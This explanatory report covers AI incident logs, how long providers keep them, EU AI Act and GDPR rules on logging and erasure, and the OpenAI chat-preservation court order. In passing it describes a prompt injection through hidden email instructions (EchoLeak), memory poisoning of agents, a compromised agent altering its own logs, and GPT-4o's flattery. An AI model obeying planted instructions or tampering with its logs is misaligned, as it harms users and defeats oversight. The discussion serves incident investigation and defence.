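# AI Incident Logs and the Privacy of Intimate User Data

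## What an AI incident log records and why investigators want all of it

An AI incident is an event in which the use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm. This is a shortened version of the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. For example, a chatbot can cause an incident by recommending a dangerous dose of medication to a patient. An AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser or an email account, can cause one by sending a user's files to a stranger.

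To find out why such an event happened, investigators start with the activity log, the stored record of a system's inputs, outputs, reasoning text, tool calls and memory changes. The company that runs the system usually holds this log. A separate access log records who opened a piece of data and when. For a medical chat, the activity log contains the conversation itself, while the access log shows only that a certain employee opened it on a certain afternoon. The retention period is how long a company keeps a record before deleting it.

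People talk to chat assistants about their health, their money and their families, so a log complete enough to explain a harm also reveals a lot about the person harmed. Deleting the log early protects that person's privacy but destroys the evidence.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of an incident in use and finds that the OECD and the European Union's AI Act count only harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes near misses. The paper lists as unsolved the question of when a single incident begins and ends. This matters to anyone preserving records, because the time limit for deletion runs from the first conversation rather than the injury.

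### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what investigators need. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which treats an accident as the end of a chain of causes, and it sorts the causes into three kinds.

System factors are features of the AI system that are the same for every user. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between user, model and tools). In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI suspected that the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

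Contextual factors are specific to the occasion, such as an ambiguous request, a tool that fails, a web page with false content, or a prompt injection (a hostile instruction hidden in material that the model reads). Cognitive errors are flaws in how the system handled the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding an input, choosing a poor action, or carrying out the right action incorrectly. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe observable behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind. In their scheme, system and contextual factors give rise to cognitive errors, which lead most directly to the harm.

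To test these explanations, investigators need the activity log, documentation of the system (including a history of changes and the exact model version), and details of the tools, down to the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives agent developers a similar list and adds the plans that an agent considered and rejected. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) concludes that neither American broker-dealer rules nor the AI Act settles whether firms must keep prompts, memory changes and reasoning as records.

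Each missing field leaves a particular question that investigators cannot answer. Without the user's prompt, they cannot check for a contextual cause such as an unclear or mistaken request. Without the tool output, they cannot tell whether the model invented a figure or copied it from an inaccurate web page. Without the reasoning text, they can still see from the final answer that something went wrong, but they can only guess at which stage.

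Ezell and colleagues illustrate the last point with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories left out the prompts and the reasoning, so the public evidence does not establish whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Reasoning text is still imperfect evidence, because it does not always match the process that produced the answer.

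Memory needs separate treatment because many assistants now carry notes from one conversation to the next. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to determine what a report on a compromised agent should contain. They add every read and write of memory to Ezell's list so that investigators can detect tampering. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) says that without this record, operators may mistake poisoned memory for a fault in the model and retrain the model when they should quarantine the memory.

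*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much less accurate diagnosis becomes when parts of the record are missing. Experts marked the step at which failure became inevitable in each of 220 failed runs from three agent systems, and automated diagnosis tools then tried to find it. With the full record, the best method that worked from the log alone found the right step in 30% of runs. This fell to 19% without the inputs to each step, and to 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. Accuracy in naming the responsible component was higher and fell proportionally less, from 66% to 54%.

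Even with complete logs, the tools were wrong about the step in seven out of ten runs. They ran on language models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but they still cannot read inputs that nobody saved. Chen and colleagues judged that at least 21% of the 184 failures in an older collection, which held only outputs, could not be attributed reliably.

### Why the same fields are intimate

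In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues examined 28 policy documents from six American AI developers in 2025. They point out that a chat carries context that a form or a search query usually lacks. For example, a chat may reveal that someone has HIV and also that they contracted it through intravenous drug use. Users also upload documents, images and voice recordings. An investigator looking for contextual causes wants this detail, which is also what a user would least want a stranger to read.

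Tool records can also expose credentials. *Soei* (2026) covers five months of one developer's work with AI coding agents. The raw logs of 16 out of 45 sessions contained strings resembling passwords or access keys. Only 44 of the affected records were human prompts, while the other 1,282 were messages and commands in which the agents had repeated these strings.

Two principles of data protection law limit such records. Data minimisation allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and storage limitation allows it to keep that data only as long as the purpose requires. Both are hard to apply to incident investigation, because nobody knows in advance which conversation, or which line of it, will matter.

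De-identification, the removal of names and other details that point to a person, lowers the risk of recognition but does not eliminate it. King and colleagues cite journalists who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifiable information, and the journalists identified at least one person from the chats they received.

In their guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording the inputs and outputs needed to reconstruct an incident, but avoiding sensitive categories such as health data unless essential. These recommendations can conflict when the harm is medical, because the health data is then the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that minimisation can leave a log too coarse for full tracing, and they list the balance between comprehensive user data and privacy as an open problem.

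### A wrong dose on day 9

An invented case shows why the form of the record matters. A user discusses a medication with a chat assistant on days 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. On day 1 the user states the prescribed dose correctly. On day 9 a wrong dose enters the assistant's memory, and the advice in the three later sessions relies on it. The user comes to harm on day 34. The provider receives a report on day 75.

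Several explanations are possible. The user may have mistyped the dose on day 9, or the assistant may have retrieved a web page with a wrong figure. Both are contextual factors. The code that condenses conversations into memory notes may have dropped a decimal point, which is a system factor. Or the model may have misread a correct figure, which is a cognitive error. A provider that fixes the wrong problem leaves other users at risk. An investigator's chances of telling these explanations apart depend heavily on which of four kinds of record is available.

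| Record | What it holds from day 9 | What an investigator can establish | What a reader learns about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Times, model version, tool names, the fact of a memory write | Memory changed on day 9 and later sessions read it | When and how often the user consulted the assistant |
| Redacted text | The conversation, with blanks for names and perhaps for figures | The order of events, but not the error if the figures are blank | Much of the medical situation, and possibly the identity |
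| Summary | A note that the user asked about a dose and the assistant saved it | The topic; the error only if the summary includes both doses | The topic and whatever else the summary includes |
| Full log | Prompt, web page, reasoning text, memory before and after | Evidence on all three kinds of cause | Everything the user typed or uploaded |

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison of this kind on business software. They built three data-processing workflows with made-up customers and planted faults, such as retrieving the wrong customer's records. They gave a diagnostic program different versions of the same trace, and it proposed a repair from each. The researchers then applied the repair and checked whether it corrected the output. Of 190 runs with wrong outputs, the program repaired all of them from the raw traces, 120 from redacted traces and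 95 from metadata alone.

Redaction also protected privacy poorly. After the researchers blanked out anything that looked like an email address or account key, a matching program could still identify the customer in 225 of 240 runs, because other identifying details remained, such as encoded email addresses in notifications. The same program identified nobody from the metadata. But an attacker who already knew how many rows of data each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs from any version of the trace, including the metadata.

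Two further versions did better. One replaced the identities with consistent pseudonyms. The other gave only the result of a comparison, for instance, that none of the retrieved records belonged to the requested customer. Both allowed all 190 repairs, and the matching program identified nobody from either. A second, independently written diagnostic program produced correct outputs in all 42 faulty cases with pseudonyms and in 39 with comparisons. In two of the three failures, the comparisons omitted a setting that the program needed.

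A similar comparison would help in the dosage example. Recording that "the dose saved on day 9 differs from the dose given on day 1" would locate the error without naming the drug, though it would not show who or what introduced it. But someone has to think of that comparison before the full text disappears. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) also warns that summaries and other reductions may discard information that a later analysis needs. The pseudonym result also may not carry over to health chats, because Xu and colleagues created pseudonyms for the same identifier formats that their attacks searched for, and a person's account of an illness has no fixed format.

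### Thirty days or six months

Investigators can't use a log that the provider has already deleted. If a provider keeps full logs for 30 days, it deletes the day 1 session on day 31, the day 9 session on day 39 and the last session on day 63, unless someone freezes the records (suspends their deletion).

| Retention rule | Day 1 | Day 9 | Day 17 | Day 25 | Day 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, freeze on day 34 | Lost | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
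| 30 days, freeze on day 75 | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Six months, freeze on day 75 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |

A freeze on day 34 saves the session in which the error arose, with five days to spare. It comes too late to save the day 1 session, where the user's original statement of the dose is the simplest proof that the memory entry was wrong. A freeze on day 40 would leave a record that begins on day 17, with the assistant repeating a wrong dose from a memory entry of unknown origin, and an investigator could easily blame the model. If nobody acts until the report arrives on day 75, no sessions will be left to investigate. Keeping logs for six months, the minimum that EU law sets for high-risk systems, would preserve all five sessions with more than three months to spare.

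Delays this long do occur. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. After consulting ChatGPT, he had spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, when the normal maximum is 7.3.

His doctors had no access to the conversation log and wrote that they would never know with certainty what output he had received. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, its answer included bromide and no specific health warning. That makes the patient's account plausible, but responses vary and depend on what came earlier in the conversation, so the new answer doesn't establish what he was told. If logs were kept for 30 days, the record of the original consultation would have been deleted about two months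 before he reached the hospital. Keeping it longer would have helped only if the doctors could also obtain it.

Deliberate attacks can take even longer to recognise. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker may compromise an agent so gradually that even a six-month log expires before anyone notices. They want the agent's full context kept in tamper-proof storage, partly because a compromised agent may alter its own logs. They concede that researchers have not yet examined in depth how logging on this scale fits with data minimisation.

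### What a longer retention period buys

More generally, let D be the delay between the first relevant interaction and the preservation of the records, and let R be the retention period. The complete history survives, and the incident can be fully investigated, only if D < R. In the dosage example, counting from day 1, D is 33 days if the records are frozen when the harm occurs and 74 days if they are frozen when it is reported.

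The number of exposed records is v × R, where v is the number of new records per day and R is the number of days each is kept. A service that logs a million conversations a day holds 30 million of them under a 30-day retention rule and about 180 million under a six-month rule.

The stock grows in proportion to R without limit, but the share of incidents open to investigation cannot pass 100%. Each added month of retention helps only with incidents whose delay before discovery falls within that month. If most harms come to light within a week, moving from 30 days to six months multiplies the exposure by six and makes only a few more cases possible to investigate. If many harms build slowly, as in the bromide case, the same move may add a large share of them. A short period also keeps the records of sudden harms while losing those of gradual ones, so investigators working under a 30-day rule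 would get a false picture of how AI systems hurt people.

Choosing a sensible R therefore requires knowing how long the delays are. Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard report form that asks for each incident's start date and detection date, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. Enough completed forms would give at least a rough distribution of delays. The paper also cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. For those incidents, the delay depended on someone noticing. Faster detection would have the same effect on the share as longer storage, without requiring more conversations to be stored.

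King and colleagues found that, as of 2025, Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if the user had opted out of model training and for five years otherwise. Google's default was 18 months, while Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Ezell and colleagues would instead base the retention period on risk. They suggest a default period that the company extends when an investigation requires it, and longer storage from the start if an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend a user's money. They acknowledge that fuller investigation may be impossible under zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store prompts and responses after processing a request.

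The privacy risk depends greatly on who can open the logs, as well as on how much they hold. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish the evidence a company logs from the smaller part it discloses in an incident report. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly argues for role-based access limits and a way to extract the minimum evidence a dispute requires. Because redaction may hinder the search for a root cause, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) favours tiered access, with full detail available only in a secure audit mode. Sidhu and colleagues add that a record should be kept each time someone opens a log. The user in the dosage example could then at least find out who had read the conversation of day 9.

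## The European Union's logging duty and its data protection law

The six-month figure in the dosage example comes from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation of AI systems. The log also falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR sets no fixed retention periods, but it requires organisations to delete personal data once they no longer need it. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the AI Act as a product safety regulation and the GDPR as a law that directly protects individual rights.

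Neither the AI Act nor the EU's data protection law overrides the other. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, restates that data protection law applies to any personal data companies handle under the Act. The only exceptions concern tests for bias and supervised trials of new systems.

### What a high-risk system must record

The logging duty covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces in full, such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to all three of these tasks:

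- identify situations in which the system poses a risk or has changed substantially
- monitor the product after its release, which is the job of the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name)
- monitor the system in use, which is the job of the deployer (an organisation that uses it professionally, such as a hospital)

For most systems, the Act does not list the fields a log must contain, and Article 12 does not mention prompts, answers, reasoning text, tool calls or memory changes. In the dosage example, a provider could argue that an entry recording the time of the memory change and the model version is enough. A regulator could reply that Article 12 requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and that nobody can identify a risk from an entry that omits the dose. Technical standards may settle such disputes, but they are late,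 and the Omnibus gives their delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

Remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that recognises faces in a crowd, is the exception. Its logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The minimum therefore includes the image of a person the system matched, but not the images of everyone else who walked past. A chat assistant could follow the same pattern and store text only around significant events. This would be difficult because a face match is evident immediately, whereas nothing looked wrong on day 9 when the assistant saved the wrong dose.

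Articles 19 and 26(6) also require providers and deployers to each keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. A statute that ordered deletion after three months would clearly shorten the period. It is less clear whether the GDPR's general principle of storage limitation can do the same, because it sets no specific time limit. The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR apply together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that the final version might be published by the end of the year.

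Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a regulator can obtain the logs by making a reasoned request. Users have no matching right under the Act, but Article 15 of the GDPR entitles them to a copy of their own personal data. A European patient like the man with bromide poisoning could use that right to recover the original advice, if the company still had it.

### Why most chat assistants fall outside the duty

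The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two ways a system can become high-risk. First, it may be a product, or the safety component of a product, that needs an independent safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, as some medical software does. Second, its intended use may appear in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. Annex III does not list ordinary conversation, even about medication.

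The classification depends on the purpose the provider gives the system in its instructions, terms and advertising. A general assistant does not become a medical device just because someone asks it about a dose. Most general chat assistants therefore fall outside the logging duty, however intimate or consequential their conversations are.

The draft guidelines may move this boundary. They would treat a provider as intending high-risk uses if it presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. Read literally, this would make an assistant advertised for almost any task high-risk. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Providers could also write clearer exclusions into all their materials, in which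 case the duty would cover few additional conversations.

### What applies in December 2026

No company has to keep logs under Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) yet, because the Omnibus postponed these duties along with the classification rules. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

| Duty | Start date |
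|---|---|
| Incident reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Serious incident reports on high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| Logging and six-month retention for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and six-month retention for Annex I products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 73 is not in the postponed part of the Act, and Pustozerova and colleagues give August 2026 as its start date. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The most natural reading is that nobody has to file a report under Article 73 before then. In the draft guidelines, the classification of a system and the "corresponding obligations" start together, which supports this reading.

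Even after these dates, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards, apart from special rules for public authorities. A chat assistant that its provider rebuilds every few months would probably be covered soon, while a hospital tool that stays the same might never be. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws offer equivalent protection and can replace parts of the AI Act. The Commission may limit the provider's logging duties in this way.

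The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act, can now order a company to retain data that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. Such an order resembles a legal hold, which suspends normal deletion to preserve records for a legal case. The power covers most assistants whose developer also built the underlying model, and it does not appear to depend on whether the assistant is high-risk. But the Office can use it only to check compliance with an obligation under the Act, and an order cannot recover logs that the company has already deleted. The Office may use the data it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

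### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national regulator. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The deadline is 15 days in most cases, 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. It runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

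If the dosage assistant were high-risk under Annex III, a provider that learned of the injury on day 75 would have until day 90 to report it. If logs were kept for six months, the day 1 session would be available until about day 182, leaving roughly three months after the report for an investigation. The provider must investigate, and it must inform the regulator before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For certified medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate device rules cover injury reports.

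The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73. According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft clarifies which events count, who must act, and how the duty interacts with reporting rules in other EU laws.

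General-purpose models have separate incident-reporting rules, which matter more for chat assistants. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Harm caused by a popular assistant could therefore be reported to the AI Office even though the assistant is not high-risk. But Article 55 sets no minimum period for keeping users' conversations, so a company may have to document an incident after deleting the log needed to explain it. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for these models acknowledges that companies cannot rely solely on reconstructing incident information afterwards.

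### What the GDPR requires of the same log

Article 5 of the GDPR requires data minimisation and storage limitation. Storage limitation applies only to data in a form that identifies people, so a company may keep anonymous statistics indefinitely. Replacing names with codes does not make data anonymous, because someone with the key can still identify the people. Article 5 also restricts reusing data for purposes incompatible with the one for which it was collected, so a company that keeps a conversation for safety investigations cannot simply use it to train a model or target advertising.

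Article 9 of the GDPR gives stronger protection to special categories of data, which include information on health, sex life, religion and political opinions. A company that logs such data needs a legal basis under Article 6, as for any personal data, and also one of the exceptions in Article 9. A legal obligation, such as the AI Act's logging duty, is a valid basis under Article 6 but is not one of the exceptions in Article 9. The exception that comes closest to covering logging in general is substantial public interest, which must rest on a law that is proportionate and contains suitable safeguards.

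It is doubtful whether the logging articles are specific enough to be such a law. For bias testing, the Omnibus includes an explicit permission to process special categories, with conditions on access, security and deletion, and links it to the public interest exception. It contains no equivalent permission for logs. A provider of a medical assistant would have to build that argument itself or rely on another exception, such as the user's explicit consent or the GDPR's provisions on health care. (A later section covers the EU's health data rules.)

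Under Article 35, a company must assess the impact on people's privacy before it begins processing that is likely to pose a high risk to them. Large-scale processing of health data is a listed example. The company must explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, what the risks are, and how it will reduce them. For an incident log, this means justifying the fields and the retention period before any incident has occurred. The amended AI Act lets deployers reuse relevant parts of this assessment in the fundamental rights assessment that some of them must also carry out.

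### An erasure request on day 40

Suppose the dosage assistant is certified medical software, the logging duties have taken effect, and the provider keeps full logs for six months. On day 40, the user asks the provider to delete everything. The injury happened six days earlier, but the provider does not know about it.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their data erased in several situations, such as when a company no longer needs the data or the person withdraws consent. Under Article 17(3)(b), the right does not apply to the extent that a company needs the data to comply with a legal obligation. The provider can rely on this exception because Article 19 of the AI Act requires it to keep the log.

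The EDPB has accepted similar reasoning for the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. Its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) acknowledge that the duty to protect minors can be a legal basis for processing personal data if the platform demonstrates that the processing is necessary and proportionate. They also advise platforms against permanently storing a user's age on the basis of that duty alone. By analogy, the logging duty would justify keeping only the data it requires, and only for as long as it requires.

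The words "to the extent" mean that the provider cannot refuse the whole request just because it needs part of the log. It has to consider each kind of data separately.

| Data | Likely result on day 40 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Times, model version, tool names, the fact of a memory change | Provider may keep it | Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act require a log of events |
| The dose the user typed, the figure on the web page, the memory note before and after | Provider may keep it only if the log cannot serve its purpose without it | The same duty, plus an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR |
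| Unrelated remarks about family or other illnesses, uploaded photographs | Provider must erase it | Nobody needs it to trace how the system worked |
| The memory note that the assistant still uses | Provider must erase it | It supports the service and is not part of the log |
| Copies for training, personalisation or marketing | Provider must erase them | The logging duty does not cover these purposes |
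| Name and contact details in the log | Provider should replace them with a code and store the key separately | It must still be able to find the records if someone reports an incident |

The second row would be the most disputed, because the doses are both the evidence and the health data. If the provider can keep only the first row, an investigator on day 75 will learn that the memory changed on day 9 but not what changed. A stored comparison of the two doses, of the kind Xu and colleagues tested, would be easier to defend because the provider could then delete both figures. The comparison would still be health data as long as the provider could link it to the user.

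The GDPR has another exception for data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. On day 40 the provider knows of no claim, and the possibility of one is a weak reason to keep a medical conversation. The reason would be much stronger after the report on day 75. Instead of requesting erasure, a user who is considering a claim can ask the company under Article 18 to restrict the use of their data, and in some cases to preserve data they need for the claim when the company would otherwise delete it.

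The provider's right to refuse deletion ends when its duty to keep the records ends. The day 1 record reaches six months on about day 182 and the day 33 record on about day 214. The provider must then delete each record, unless it has an appropriate reason to keep it longer, such as an investigation. Privacy regulators noted that companies had difficulty setting retention periods and removing personal data from backups, according to a summary of the EDPB's work on erasure that Europrivacy republished.

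If the user made the same request in December 2026, or made it to a general assistant outside the high-risk category, the provider could not rely on Article 19. Without another legal reason to keep the log, it would ordinarily have to erase the conversation. The GDPR gives the provider a month to respond, or longer for complex requests. Even if it took the full month, the evidence from day 9 would be gone by about day 70, just before the report arrived.

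### Whether six months is too short or too long

Pustozerova and colleagues object that the logging articles prescribe no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation (one agent handing a task to another). The six-month minimum can also be too short to trace the gradual attacks they warn about. Suppose an attacker plants a false memory entry on day 1 and the agent first acts on it on day 200. If logs are kept only for the minimum period, the record of who wrote the entry is deleted around day 182. An investigator who preserves the logs on day 200 will see the agent act on the entry but not who wrote it.

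The reporting duty in Article 73 does not close this gap, because a compromise must cause harm to trigger it. A provider that discovers a planted entry before anyone is harmed does not have to report it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* adds that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls can miss failures between people and AI systems, such as confusion about who was supposed to check a result. Catching these failures would mean recording more about both users and the staff who work with the system.

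Six months is a minimum, and the retention period must suit the system's purpose. A regulator could argue that an agent whose memory lasts several years needs a longer log. Pustozerova and colleagues expect that companies may log more than the law requires, for security and in their own interest.

A legal minimum retention period is a danger to privacy because it tends to become the default for everything a company stores. A regulator can easily check whether a log goes back six months, but showing that a particular line was unnecessary takes a detailed argument. Engineers also find it simpler to apply one retention rule to a whole database than to separate the high-risk uses from the rest.

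A service that applies the 180-day rule to every conversation can store far more than the logging duty requires. A service with a million conversations a day, 2% of which involve a high-risk use, would hold about 33 million at any time if it kept the high-risk ones for 180 days and the others for 30. If it kept them all for 180 days, it would hold 180 million, more than five times as many, and nearly all the additional ones would fall outside the logging duty.

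We don't yet have direct evidence of how companies will respond, because the duty has not begun. The policies that King and colleagues examined in 2025 suggest that a legal minimum is not the main reason for long retention, since several American developers already kept chats for well over six months without one. In principle, the GDPR also limits how far companies can extend the six-month rule, because a duty that covers high-risk systems gives them no legal basis for keeping other conversations. The strength of that limit will depend on whether privacy regulators check for data kept without a legal basis as closely as safety regulators check for missing logs.

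Applying a single retention period to the whole log makes this conflict worse than necessary. A company could instead keep the record of who or what wrote a memory entry for as long as the assistant uses that entry, and delete the surrounding conversation much sooner. An investigator could then trace the false entry from day 1 on day 200 without the company having to keep six months of unrelated conversation. The AI Act permits this for assistants outside the high-risk category. For high-risk systems, whether it is allowed would depend on how much of the conversation regulators regard as part of the log.

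## The court order that made OpenAI keep deleted chats

A lawsuit can force a company to keep chats that no logging law covers. In American civil cases, a company must keep its relevant records (a "legal hold") once someone sues it or it should expect a suit. In 2025, the court in a copyright case against OpenAI extended the hold to chats that ChatGPT users had deleted.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to train AI models. The federal courts later sent a dozen similar cases to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence. The newspapers wanted ChatGPT's logs as possible evidence that the chatbot reproduced their articles.

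The newspapers, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), argue that OpenAI's hold should have begun when the Times sued. They cite Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a court repair the harm when a party loses electronic records it should have kept. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge may tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to that party.

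### The order of 13 May 2025

In January 2025 Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, and asked instead whether it could separate or anonymise the chats of users who had requested deletion. By May OpenAI still had not said whether it would do so without a court order. Her *Order* of 13 May (Wang, 2025) therefore directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law required it.

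LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025) reports that the order covered temporary chats, conversations with customised versions of ChatGPT, queries that used web browsing, and API responses (output sent to other companies' software). OpenAI (2025) protested the next day that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that deleted chats would add little to the tens of billions it already kept.

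That argument depends on deleted chats resembling the ones users keep. Wang (2025) doubted this in a second *Order* on 16 May. She had earlier imagined a user who uses ChatGPT to get round the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and deletes the evidence. If many people did this, a sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying. According to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), she stressed at a hearing on 27 May that the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public.

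Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they are infringing copyright. He also pointed out that OpenAI's user agreement allowed the company to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

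The inference justifies keeping some deleted chats, but it is a weak reason to keep all of them. The hold also preserved conversations about illness or divorce that people had deleted. A random sample of one in every thousand deleted chats might have been enough to show whether they contained more newspaper text than the chats users kept. Wang invited proposals for a test of this kind, and OpenAI later searched some of its recent logs under a court-ordered sampling exercise. The results are redacted in the public version of the News Plaintiffs' motion.

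### How the hold ended

The two sides agreed to end the hold, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the agreement on 9 October in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI's duty to save newly deleted chats ended as of 26 September, after 136 days. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already preserved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where users have a legal right to erasure. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to several dozen listed websites, most of which appear from their names to be news sites.

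OpenAI has told the court that it keeps chats for 30 days after they are marked for deletion, so the order could save chats that users had deleted since about mid-April 2025. The order came 503 days after the Times sued, too late to save chats deleted in 2024.

A legal hold in one case helps with unrelated incidents only by chance. If the American user in a case like the dosage example had deleted the day 9 session in June 2025, the order would have required OpenAI to keep it. But the order did not give the user, a doctor or a safety investigator the right to read it.

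### OpenAI's offer to search first

The next dispute was over which chats the newspapers could see. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, they first asked for 1.4 billion. They later asked for 120 million, then accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024 and left out temporary chats, business (Enterprise) chats and deleted chats, which had caused the earlier dispute. In January 2026 the newspapers asked for potentially millions of deleted chats as well, as Belanger (2026) reported in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*.

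OpenAI then offered to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those that involved the newspapers' work. In its November objection, OpenAI (2025) estimated that 200 to 1,200 of the chats (0.001% to 0.006%) could matter to the case. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed in December, OpenAI argued that handing over the full sample violated the rule of proportionality, under which demands for evidence must match the needs of the case. News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's privacy concern a pretext.

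Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample and then refused to reconsider. She noted that OpenAI had spent time and money de-identifying all 20 million chats, which made little sense if it had never meant to hand them over. On 5 January 2026 Stein upheld her rulings as "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

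OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretaps. Stein held that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people who are wiretapped, because the users gave their words to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He added that OpenAI had cited no case requiring a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. The distinction from wiretapping is sound, but it only concerns how OpenAI got the chats. They can still be intimate, and someone who tells a chatbot about a miscarriage has not chosen to share it with a newspaper's lawyers.

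The newspapers had good reasons to want the chats that didn't match the search. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT copies their work, and they couldn't check that rate without knowing what the search missed. A search for copied sentences would also miss summaries that let readers skip the article. And under OpenAI's proposal, OpenAI, the defendant, would have run the search that determined which chats the newspapers could see.

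A neutral expert could have run the search instead, or the newspapers could have run it on OpenAI's premises. The newspapers had already searched the training data that second way, in San Francisco, on laptops that OpenAI supplied. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said OpenAI's engineers had erased the newspapers' programs and results from one machine. This arrangement exposes fewer people's data, but the company that holds the records has to cooperate.

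### Whether de-identification works on life stories

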